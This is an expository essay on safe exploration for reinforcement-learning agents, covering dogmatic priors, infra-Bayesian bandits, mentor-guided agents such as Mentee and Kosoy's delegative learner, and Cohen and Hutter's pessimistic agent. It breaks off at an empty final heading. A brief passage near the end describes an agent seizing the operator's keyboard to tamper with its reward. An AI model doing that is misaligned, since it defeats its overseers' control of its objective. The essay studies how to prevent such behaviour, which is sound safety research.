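The same kind of reasoning can keep the delivery robot away from the ledge. Suppose it is considering leaning out one last time, and gives probability $p$ to the heaven environment in which this lean starts the maximal rewards. If it is in that environment, leaning out is worth 0.81. If not, the robot spends three steps without a reward, takes a 1% risk of falling and goes back to the path, which is worth about 0.43. Staying on the path is worth 0.6, so the robot should lean out only if $p$ is greater than about 44%. By the Try Everything Lemma, a strongly optimal robot must keep leaning out even if $p$ is one in a billion.

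The Bayes-optimal robot is probably being sensible on this ledge, but it has no special aversion to being destroyed. It treats destruction as an outcome with a value of 0, and will risk it if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose an action would bring a reward of 1 forever with probability 61% and destroy the robot with probability 39%. The action is worth 0.61 and the path is worth 0.6, so the robot chooses the action.

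### The dogmatic prior

How much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends on its prior, and some priors stop it from exploring at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$, as long as the expected value of following $\pi$ stays above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which can be as low as we like. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because fear of hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary "ideology" $\pi$.

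To construct it, start with an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over all computable environments. Then define a hell environment $\rho$ that gives the same observations and rewards as $\xi$, with the same probabilities, as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\rho$ gives a reward of 0, and it goes on doing so forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

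Only the ratio of the two weights matters here. Every environment has some weight in $\xi'$, so an agent that maximises expected reward under $\xi'$ is still a version of AIXI.

While the agent follows $\pi$, its experience can't shift any weight between $\rho$ and $\xi$, because they make identical predictions. The agent therefore always gives $\rho$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this means that it remains 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. If it disobeys, it expects 0 from $\rho$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the value of disobeying is at most

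$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

If the agent follows $\pi$, it expects the value that $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$. As long as that value is above $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice.

A commenter in the online discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* describes an agent that qualifies as an AIXI but keeps printing "I am stupid" for a very long time. The comment explains that if the agent's prior predicted terrible rewards for what it actually does, experience would soon correct that prediction. The agent's false belief survives only because it concerns actions the agent never takes.

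With a low enough threshold $\varepsilon$, AIXI will imitate $\pi$ for any number of steps we choose. Only finitely many histories are possible in those steps, and $\pi$ has positive value under $\xi$ after each of them, so we can set $\varepsilon$ below all these values. If the imitation lasts long enough, the steps after it carry almost no discount weight, so AIXI's initial value is as close as we like to that of $\pi$ in every environment.

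A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform absurdly badly even in easy environments. In a bandit, it can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward, however small. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at this task because it ignores any predicted loss of future reward.

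The policy can also be reckless. For any number of days, there is a prior under which the Bayes-optimal robot leans out over the ledge every day for that long, unless it falls first. If a designer instead chose a policy already known to be safe, the robot would still abandon it when the policy's expected value fell below $\varepsilon$, and it would then have no experience of anything else to guide it.

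### How much does this count against Bayes-optimality?

Leike and Hutter regard the Turing machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, and nobody would build the dogmatic prior into an agent by accident. Their theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary-looking prior would make AIXI behave this badly. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine that excludes the bad ones. The dogmatic machine is also close to the original in terms of program length, since for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a program written for the original needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

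A difference of 7 bits hardly matters to a program that only predicts. In the corresponding theory of prediction, the number of mistakes on any computable sequence has a finite bound, and changing the machine raises the bound only by a constant. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data always correct its mistakes. An agent's actions determine what it sees, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its mistakes.

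Other definitions of optimality don't free AIXI from this dependence. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. If two policies act differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. AIXI also has the highest possible score on a well-known measure of intelligence, a policy's average value over all computable environments weighted by a prior, but only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under a different prior, its score can be close to the lowest possible.

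Bayes-optimality does guarantee good behaviour in some smaller classes of environment. One is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, provided that the agent's horizon keeps growing. Leike explains that an agent can explore such an environment to any given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, the agent gives up a vanishing share of the reward it cares about during these steps, so exploring thoroughly is eventually worthwhile. Exploring also can't trap the agent in hell permanently, because no environment in the class has a permanent hell. If the horizon stays bounded, the guarantee fails, and a dogmatic prior can again lock the agent into a poor policy.

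Leike also points out that the problem comes from what the agent chooses to try. If another policy generates the history and explores enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from it can learn all it needs to act optimally.

### Why not simply prefer it?

Cohen and colleagues remark that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable given their theorem. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why they concluded that artificial agents need something like parents, and not that we should aim for Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality.

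Cohen replied that the two ideas are compatible, since the simplest version of parenting would help an agent that is Bayes-optimal. Such an agent needs help because we can say little in general about how much it will explore or learn, which depends on the prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Every agent has to trade learning against safety. Cohen thought that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no reason to assume that it strikes the right one. If people can steer the agent towards situations where the conflict is less severe, we might as well use their help.

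Another participant looked for a useful guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality, but found it hard to avoid returning to expected reward. If we want a policy that does well across a range of environments, weighted by how plausible we find them, we want a Bayes-optimal policy. This is a good argument for maximising expected reward under a prior we have reason to trust, but it doesn't help us choose the prior, which is where Cohen sees the difficulty.

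A designer who doesn't trust the prior can make the agent explore more, as BayesExp does, so that experience corrects the prior's mistakes. But Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also destroys the agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Leike wrote in 2016, in a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

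### What a wrong prior costs

An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the prior matters when one option is dangerous. It compares Bayesian agents with one based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making that allows for uncertainty without probabilities. Where an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the action with the best worst case.

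In one infra-Bayesian example, the first of two arms pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first arm has been paying better, because past payouts from such a mechanism don't predict future ones.

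The most relevant experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, a reward of −1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. A pull of the 0.7 arm then yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the 0.3 arm. In a safe world, an agent that cautiously chooses the 0.3 arm gives up an average of 0.4 per pull.

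Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The researchers gave some of the Bayesian agents a badly wrong probability. The greedy Bayesian agent pulls the arm with the higher expected reward on the next step, so it only approximates a Bayes-optimal agent, which would also consider what it could learn from a pull. A second Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling.

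| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
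| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the greedy agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. Both typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Thompson sampling agent with the same correct prior typically pulled it three times. The agents couldn't avoid the trapped arm entirely, because the arms look alike at the start and an agent has to pull them to find out which one gives more reward.

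In a typical run with the wrong prior, the greedy agent pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times out of 100, and Thompson sampling hardly helped. The agent had little chance to correct its belief in time, because a risky world looks almost the same as a safe one until the catastrophe happens. At a 1% risk per pull, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred pulls is 63%, which is close to the observed rate.

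With these figures, an agent that gives probability $q$ to a risky world expects $0.7 - 10q$ from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it should avoid the better-paying arm if $q$ is above 4%. An agent that believed 10% of worlds were risky when the true figure was 99% would be badly wrong, but it would still make the cautious choice. The choice depends on whether the prior is above or below 4%, and that threshold depends on how large the possible loss is.

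In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 for the Bayesian agents, because it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 to guard against a trap that usually wasn't there. When only 1% of worlds are risky, consistent caution adds about four times as much regret on average as it prevents. So the infra-Bayesian agent beat the greedy Bayesian agent only when the greedy agent's prior underestimated the danger. Infra-Bayesian caution protects against a bad prior, but it keeps adding regret even if the prior was fine.

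The catastrophe in this bandit is a large loss but not strictly a trap, since the agent can still pull any arm afterwards. The agents also knew from the start what kind of danger to look for. If an agent instead considered the worst case over all computable environments, its caution would be useless, because some environment always fits its history and gives a reward of 0 from then on, so every action has the same worst case. Worst-case reasoning can guide an agent only if it excludes some environments, as pessimistic agents do by considering only those they still find plausible.

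## Can a mentor do the dangerous exploring instead?

An agent can learn from actions that someone else chooses. If a person who knows about the ledge steers the delivery robot for a while, the robot sees what happens without having to choose the risky experiments itself. In the online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen said roughly that exploration isn't safe, so a person or some other trusted entity should do it for the agent. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that works this way.

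### How Mentee decides when to defer

On each step, either Mentee or its mentor chooses the action, and Mentee observes the result either way. The mentor could be a person, or an existing program that people trust but that isn't very good at the task. Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert" because their results don't require the mentor to be anywhere near optimal. But the designers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they are worried about, so an agent learning to fly, for example, needs a pilot as its mentor.

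Like the other Bayesian agents, Mentee has beliefs about the environment. It also has beliefs about the mentor's policy, which it updates only after steps on which the mentor acted. The true environment and the mentor's actual policy must both be among the candidates Mentee considers, and both priors must have finite entropy.

With these beliefs, Mentee can estimate what it would learn by deferring. For each number of steps $m$, it imagines handing over control for that long and averages over the mentor policies and environments it considers possible. This gives an expected information gain, the quantity that also drives Inq's exploration, except that learning about the mentor counts too. Mentee then defers with probability

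$$\beta(h_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\!\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The designer sets the constant $\eta$. If Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would with the same beliefs.

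Inq searches for the most informative plan, while Mentee considers only what the mentor would probably do. Suppose the mentor never leans out over the ledge, and Mentee starts by giving equal probability to this policy and to one that leans out on half of all visits. After the mentor has steered it past the ledge ten times without leaning out, Mentee's odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the policy that never leans. Even if leaning out would teach Mentee one bit about the ledge, it now expects less than 0.01 bits from deferring to the mentor there again, so it will rarely defer. Inq could still gain the full bit by leaning out itself, and there would still be a real chance of it doing so.

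### What the two theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for Mentee, provided that its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. With probability 1,

$$\beta(h_{<t})\to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{M}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big)\;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $V^{M}$ is the value of Mentee's policy, and $V^{h}$ is the value if the mentor chose every action from that point on. In the long run, Mentee needs almost no help and does at least as well as the mentor would. An agent that always deferred would also match the mentor, but it would take up all the mentor's time and could never do better.

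Deferral fades for the same reason that Inq's exploration does, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. The theorem gives no rate for this, but for a bandit with unknown payout rates, Cohen and colleagues calculate that the information expected from one more pull of an arm falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ pulls, so the 2,000th pull is expected to give about half as much information as the 1,000th.

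As the remaining information runs out, Mentee learns to predict accurately what would happen over any fixed number of steps if the mentor took over. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, because it keeps seeing them. Suppose Mentee kept earning 0.5 per step where the mentor would earn 0.6. It would eventually estimate both figures almost correctly, and because it maximises expected reward, it wouldn't stay with the worse policy.

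This argument doesn't require Mentee to know what happens under any other policy, so the Try Everything Lemma doesn't apply to Mentee. If the mentor never leans out over the ledge, Mentee can satisfy both theorems without ever learning what would happen if it leaned out.

### How Mentee can still be ruined

Cohen and colleagues say they have made only Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while exploiting.

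Exploiting can also mean trying something new. When Mentee doesn't defer, it acts like any other Bayes-optimal agent, so it would lean out over the ledge if it thought a heaven environment was likely enough, even if it had never seen its mentor do so. Deferring replaces exploration for the sake of information, but Mentee still takes gambles that look worthwhile under its prior.

The theorem about value doesn't rule out such a disaster. It would still hold if Mentee fell off the ledge on its first day, because a mentor who took control of the fallen robot would do no better. Plaut and colleagues therefore put Mentee's guarantee in the same category as asymptotic optimality.

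Alternatively, the agent could act while a mentor blocks anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better solution if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they doubt that mentors can usually do this. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins to carry it out.

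### Mentee in a grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in *AIXIjs*, on 10 by 10 grids with walls, dispensers and traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, where the agent received −30 on every step forever. One step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

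The agents planned as in the earlier test of Inq, but simulated 1,200 futures per decision instead of 600. Mentee earned more reward, averaged over 20 runs, than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor never fell into one, but it wandered at random, while Mentee could return to a dispenser once it had found one. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its probability of deferring decayed slowly, and its approximate planner made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

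Mentee's prior helped it a lot. Mentee started with equal probabilities that each cell was empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so it knew that traps existed and roughly how common they were. If it entered an unknown cell, it had a 25% chance of receiving −30 per step forever and could otherwise expect at most 0.75 per step, for an average of about −6.9 at best. Mentee therefore had a strong reason not to enter unknown cells on its own, and it could learn about them by following a mentor who never entered a trap. It also started with a simple and correct family of mentor models, in which the mentor picks uniformly from some set of directions in each cell.

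The experiment shows that leaving exploration to a mentor can work very well when the mentor knows about the exact danger the agent faces. It hardly tests the weakness that Cohen and colleagues admit, since a Mentee with these beliefs had little chance to generalise badly. A Mentee whose prior made traps seem rare might have walked into one while looking for a dispenser.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

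Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, published two years before the final version of the Mentee paper, meets a stricter standard but in a much smaller class of environments. Kosoy bounds the agent's regret against the best possible policy, and that regret includes all the reward lost to a fall on the first day.

To make this possible, Kosoy assumes that the agent faces one of a finite number of Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. The agent observes the state and can either act or delegate the action to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", which means two things:

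- In every state, the advisor takes only actions that preserve the best long-term value, and so never enters a trap.
- In every state, there is a long-term optimal action that the advisor takes with a probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

A sane advisor can still perform badly. In a bandit with no traps, an advisor who picks arms at random is sane if $\epsilon$ is small enough. An earlier version of the theory required the advisor to choose the optimal action more often than any other, a condition that Kosoy relaxed in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017).

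Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. The agent works in short intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plans to follow the optimal policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action in this state under *every* hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, since otherwise it could never take even a tiny risk.

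At the ledge, the agent might draw a hypothesis under which leaning out is optimal, while under another, a sane advisor would never lean out. The agent delegates to the advisor and watches. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the advisor must lean out more than 10% of the time if the first hypothesis is true. After 44 delegations without a lean, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second have fallen to less than 1% of what they were. The agent can learn from what the advisor doesn't do because it knows that the advisor never entirely neglects an optimal action.

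By the same reasoning, the agent has to delegate only a limited number of times. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so it can expect to learn something each time, and the total uncertainty among $N$ hypotheses is only $\ln N$. Cohen and colleagues summarise the method as taking an action in a state only if the agent has seen the mentor take it there. Kosoy's rule is more flexible than that, because evidence from one state can eliminate hypotheses about another.

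Kosoy proves that the regret, as a fraction of the largest possible reward, is at most a constant multiple of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and that the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its relative regret shrinks tenfold and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. But the multiple grows with the number of hypotheses, $N$, at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, $N^{3/2}$ is 1,000, so unless the theorem's unspecified constant is very small, the bound is informative only once the horizon reaches around a trillion steps. The designer must also choose the agent's settings in advance to suit the discount factor.

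The agent still runs a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis and losing its protection against traps. A more practical difficulty is finding a sane advisor, since a person may not know which actions are traps. We could instead define sanity by the advisor's own beliefs, but then the agent would do well only according to the advisor's understanding of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that these models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but added that Kosoy sees them as already capturing some of the most essential features of the problem.

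### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it needs some way to carry over what it learned in one state to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice remains nearly as good in similar states. They represent each state as a point in $n$-dimensional space. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$,

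$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

An agent that uses the mentor's advice from state $s'$ in state $s$ therefore adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same response as a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

A mentor and this assumption aren't enough by themselves. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. They avoid this result by requiring the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version assumes that the class has limited VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers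 its policies can produce, and that the environment doesn't concentrate too much probability on a few states.

The 2025 paper extends this approach to earning reward in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. The agent asks the mentor on a small, random share of steps and uses the answers to train a predictor of the mentor's choices. In each new state, the agent takes the predicted action if the mentor has recommended that action in a close enough state, and otherwise asks the mentor.

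The predictor makes few mistakes because the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class. When it does make a mistake, the agent acts on it only if the mentor chose that action within some small distance $\varepsilon$, so each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. If the predictor makes $R$ mistakes on average, the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon R$. For a planned lifetime of $T$ steps, Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ and the rate of random questions so that this total goes to zero as $T$ grows.

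They then show that the agent's regret is at most $T+1$ times such a bound, and that both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore go to zero. The loss is measured against a mentor who starts in the same state as the agent but then follows a separate course, so the agent's early mistakes count here too.

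Over a million steps, the random questions alone take up about 3% of the agent's time in one dimension and 53% in ten. Lowering the ten-dimensional share to 10% would take a lifetime of $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could reduce this share. They also acknowledge that their agent must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

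| Agent | Environments | What the helper must be like | Guarantee | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable ones | Follows a policy in a known class | Deferral fades to zero, and value at least matches the benchmark in the limit | The mentor, taking over from the agent's current position |
| Kosoy's agent | Finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states | Never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | Regret and delegations grow more slowly than the horizon | The optimal policy from the start |
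| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Markov decision processes with infinitely many states | Follows a policy in a known, learnable class, with advice that carries over to similar states | Regret and questions grow more slowly than time | The mentor from the start |

### When there is nobody to ask

Mentors may be too expensive or too few to supervise every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* therefore studies an agent that can refuse to act instead of asking a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy can bring a reward of at most 1 but may cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

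An agent can act only near the familiar situation, widen that region when it has more rounds to play, and stop acting where the evidence shows harm. Its average regret then goes to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, no agent can achieve this, and the sensible choice is to abstain every time. Abstaining also teaches the agent nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. The method also requires a harmless way to do nothing, which a parked delivery robot has but an aircraft in flight doesn't.

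### Is matching the mentor too modest?

A mentor's ignorance limits these guarantees. Suppose the delivery robot's mentor always takes a path that earns 0.6 per step and never uses a second path that would earn 0.9. Mentee could satisfy both its theorems without ever trying the second path. Kosoy's agent would find the second path, but only because a sane advisor must sometimes take it.

Matching the mentor is a minimum, and Mentee can do better, as it did in the grid. It sees rewards and plans for itself, so it can combine pieces of what the mentor has shown it into something the mentor never did. Plaut and colleagues' agent is less able to do this because it learns only from the mentor's choices, not from rewards.

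Cohen and colleagues don't claim that mentor-level performance is enough, and they leave open whether an agent could meet a stronger guarantee without the dangerous exploration that asymptotic optimality requires. A participant in the online discussion was looking for such a guarantee, but Cohen could suggest only the theorem about matching the mentor. The participant proposed comparing the agent with the best algorithm in a restricted class that excludes simply picking the best answer. But obvious classes, such as all algorithms that run in a reasonable time, include some that pick the best answer by luck.

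One way to raise the standard is to have several mentors. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent for general environments that combines mentors with pessimism about unprecedented situations. It proves that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor would, or better, on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, that leaves about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps, whereas Mentee's theorems give no rate. The comparison still starts from the agent's current position, and the best mentor may change with the situation.

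Kosoy's result also suggests comparing the agent with the best policy made up of actions the mentor might take. This would let the agent far surpass a mentor who acts well only occasionally. In a general environment, however, the proof of the Try Everything Lemma would then apply to every behaviour composed of such actions, because any of them might lead to heaven the next time it is tried. This is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem. The agent would have to keep trying all of these behaviours, so it would be safe only if none of them could be fatal, including those the mentor would almost never carry out.

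Even a careful mentor may not meet that condition after the agent has acted on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of what others did before. A mentor who would never open a gas valve and then strike a match might still strike one without knowing that the agent had left the valve open.

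## Can an agent avoid everything unprecedented and still learn?

Designers can forbid an agent to strike a match near an open gas valve because they know what would happen, but they can't write a rule against a danger that nobody has thought of. An agent could avoid even that danger if it refused to be the first to do anything, harmful or not. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that comes close to this and still eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

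### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent ranks its candidate environments by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It judges every policy by its value in whichever of these environments is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^{\beta} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}),$$

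where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of environments it has kept.

Suppose the delivery robot gives 90% of its belief to an environment in which leaning out over the ledge starts the maximal rewards, 6% to one in which it falls, and 4% to many environments with tiny weights. A Bayes-optimal robot leans out, because $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$ is already more than the 0.6 it earns on the path. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic robot must also consider the environment in which it falls, so leaning out has a worst-case value of 0 and it stays on the path. With $\beta = 0.8$, it would consider only the first environment and lean out.

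Such an agent rarely tries anything new on its own, so it has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates the reward the mentor would get there. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own best worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the estimate is 0.6 and the agent's own value is 0.5, it defers with a probability of 5%. It also defers if its own value is 0. To ensure this happens only finitely often, Cohen and Hutter assume that the actual rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount.

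With probability 1, deferral falls to zero and the agent's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's, as Mentee's also does. Pessimism doesn't prevent this because any environment the agent never stops giving some credence must eventually match the true one on the results of the agent's own actions, so the worst case among these environments matches the truth too. If the mentor still seemed to be doing better, the agent would keep some fixed chance of deferring, and its remaining environments would eventually match the true one on the mentor's results as well. Copying the mentor would then have a higher worst-case value than the agent's own policy, and the agent would switch.

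### A hell that experience can't rule out

In the safety theorem, an event $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action, such as all those in which the robot has just leaned out. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so nothing it sees is evidence for $\mu$ over $\mu_E$. Bayes' rule scales both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at its initial value, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, however long the agent goes without $E$.

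The environments the agent leaves out have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ alone has more weight than that, the agent must consider it, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst case and defers if there is none, so it doesn't cause $E$ itself.

The argument can fail only if an unlucky run of observations lowers the weight of the true environment, because $\mu_E$ then loses weight with it. Such runs are rare. By Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the true environment's weight ever falls to a thousandth of its initial value is at most one in a thousand, and the same goes for any other fraction. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ before the mentor does is therefore at least

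$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Cohen and Hutter call this the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. The designers never have to describe $E$. They only need a class of environments large enough to contain $\mu_E$. One such class is all environments that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, provided $E$ can be checked within those limits. The proof also covers many events at once, because the only possible failure, a fall in the weight of the true environment, is the same for all of them.

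The proof mirrors that of the Try Everything Lemma, with hell in place of heaven. Adding a heaven to a set of environments can't raise the minimum, so heavens don't matter to the pessimistic agent, just as hells don't matter to a strongly optimal one. But a strongly optimal agent must respond to a heaven of any weight, while the pessimistic agent can ignore a hell that weighs less than $1-\beta$. The dogmatic prior also relies on a hell, but the designer has to give that hell nearly all the weight. A tiny weight is enough for the pessimistic agent because it considers only the worst case.

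Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism could also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward, and the agent can't tell whether it is being rewarded for satisfying the operator or for the number that arrives from the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities expects little reward from doing so, because it would make the operator unhappy and its reward may depend on the operator's satisfaction.

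### How pessimistic must it be?

The bound demands a great deal of pessimism. Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of 0.001 and $\mu_E$ with a hundredth of that, so that $c_E = 0.01$. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, we need

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \;=\; 10^{-7},$$

which means $\beta = 0.9999999$. The agent may ignore only one ten-millionth of its belief.

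Cohen and Hutter's remedy is to let the mentor choose every action for a long initial period, then treat the agent's beliefs at the end of it as its new prior. If the true environment's weight has risen to 1/2 by then, $\beta = 0.99995$ is enough. But $c_E$ doesn't change as long as $E$ hasn't happened, so $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9999 even if the true environment's weight were close to 1. That weight may also stay well below 1, because watching the mentor can't eliminate environments that differ from the true one only after something the mentor never does. If these environments start with nine times the true environment's weight, its weight can never rise above 10%.

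Such an agent can still act, even though every history is new in some respect, because it guards only against unprecedented events with fairly short descriptions. This limit follows from the fact that at most $1/(1-\beta)$ environments can weigh more than $1-\beta$. "The millionth step has arrived" is one such event, and no action can prevent it. If the matching hell has enough weight, the agent lets its mentor act at step one million, receives a normal reward and rules out that hell. A particular arrangement of leaves on the path is also unprecedented, but it takes so long to describe that its hell weighs almost nothing. The agent would also fail to avoid a new danger that takes equally long to describe.

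Nobody could run this agent with a rich class of environments. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by going through every possible future up to a certain length. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values accurate to 0.01, that length is 44 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about $5\times10^{39}$ such futures, and for every decision the algorithm has to evaluate them in each environment it considers. Cohen and Hutter hope that cruder versions will keep some of the agent's safety.

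### Outgrowing the mentor

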